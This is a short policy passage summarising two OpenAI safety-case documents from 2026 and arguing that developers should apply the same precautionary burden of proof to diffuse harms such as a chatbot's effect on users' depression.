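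In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the discussion to release, with measures to contain models, test their alignment and prevent misuse. These are mostly precautions against a model that escapes control or helps an attacker, so a model could satisfy them and still slightly worsen the mood of everyone who talks to it.

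When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached a dangerous capability threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having reached it, even without direct evidence. The same rule would work well for diffuse harms. A developer applying it to depression would assume that its chatbot's effect exceeds the margin until a study shows otherwise, which is the same burden of proof that a non-inferiority test imposes.
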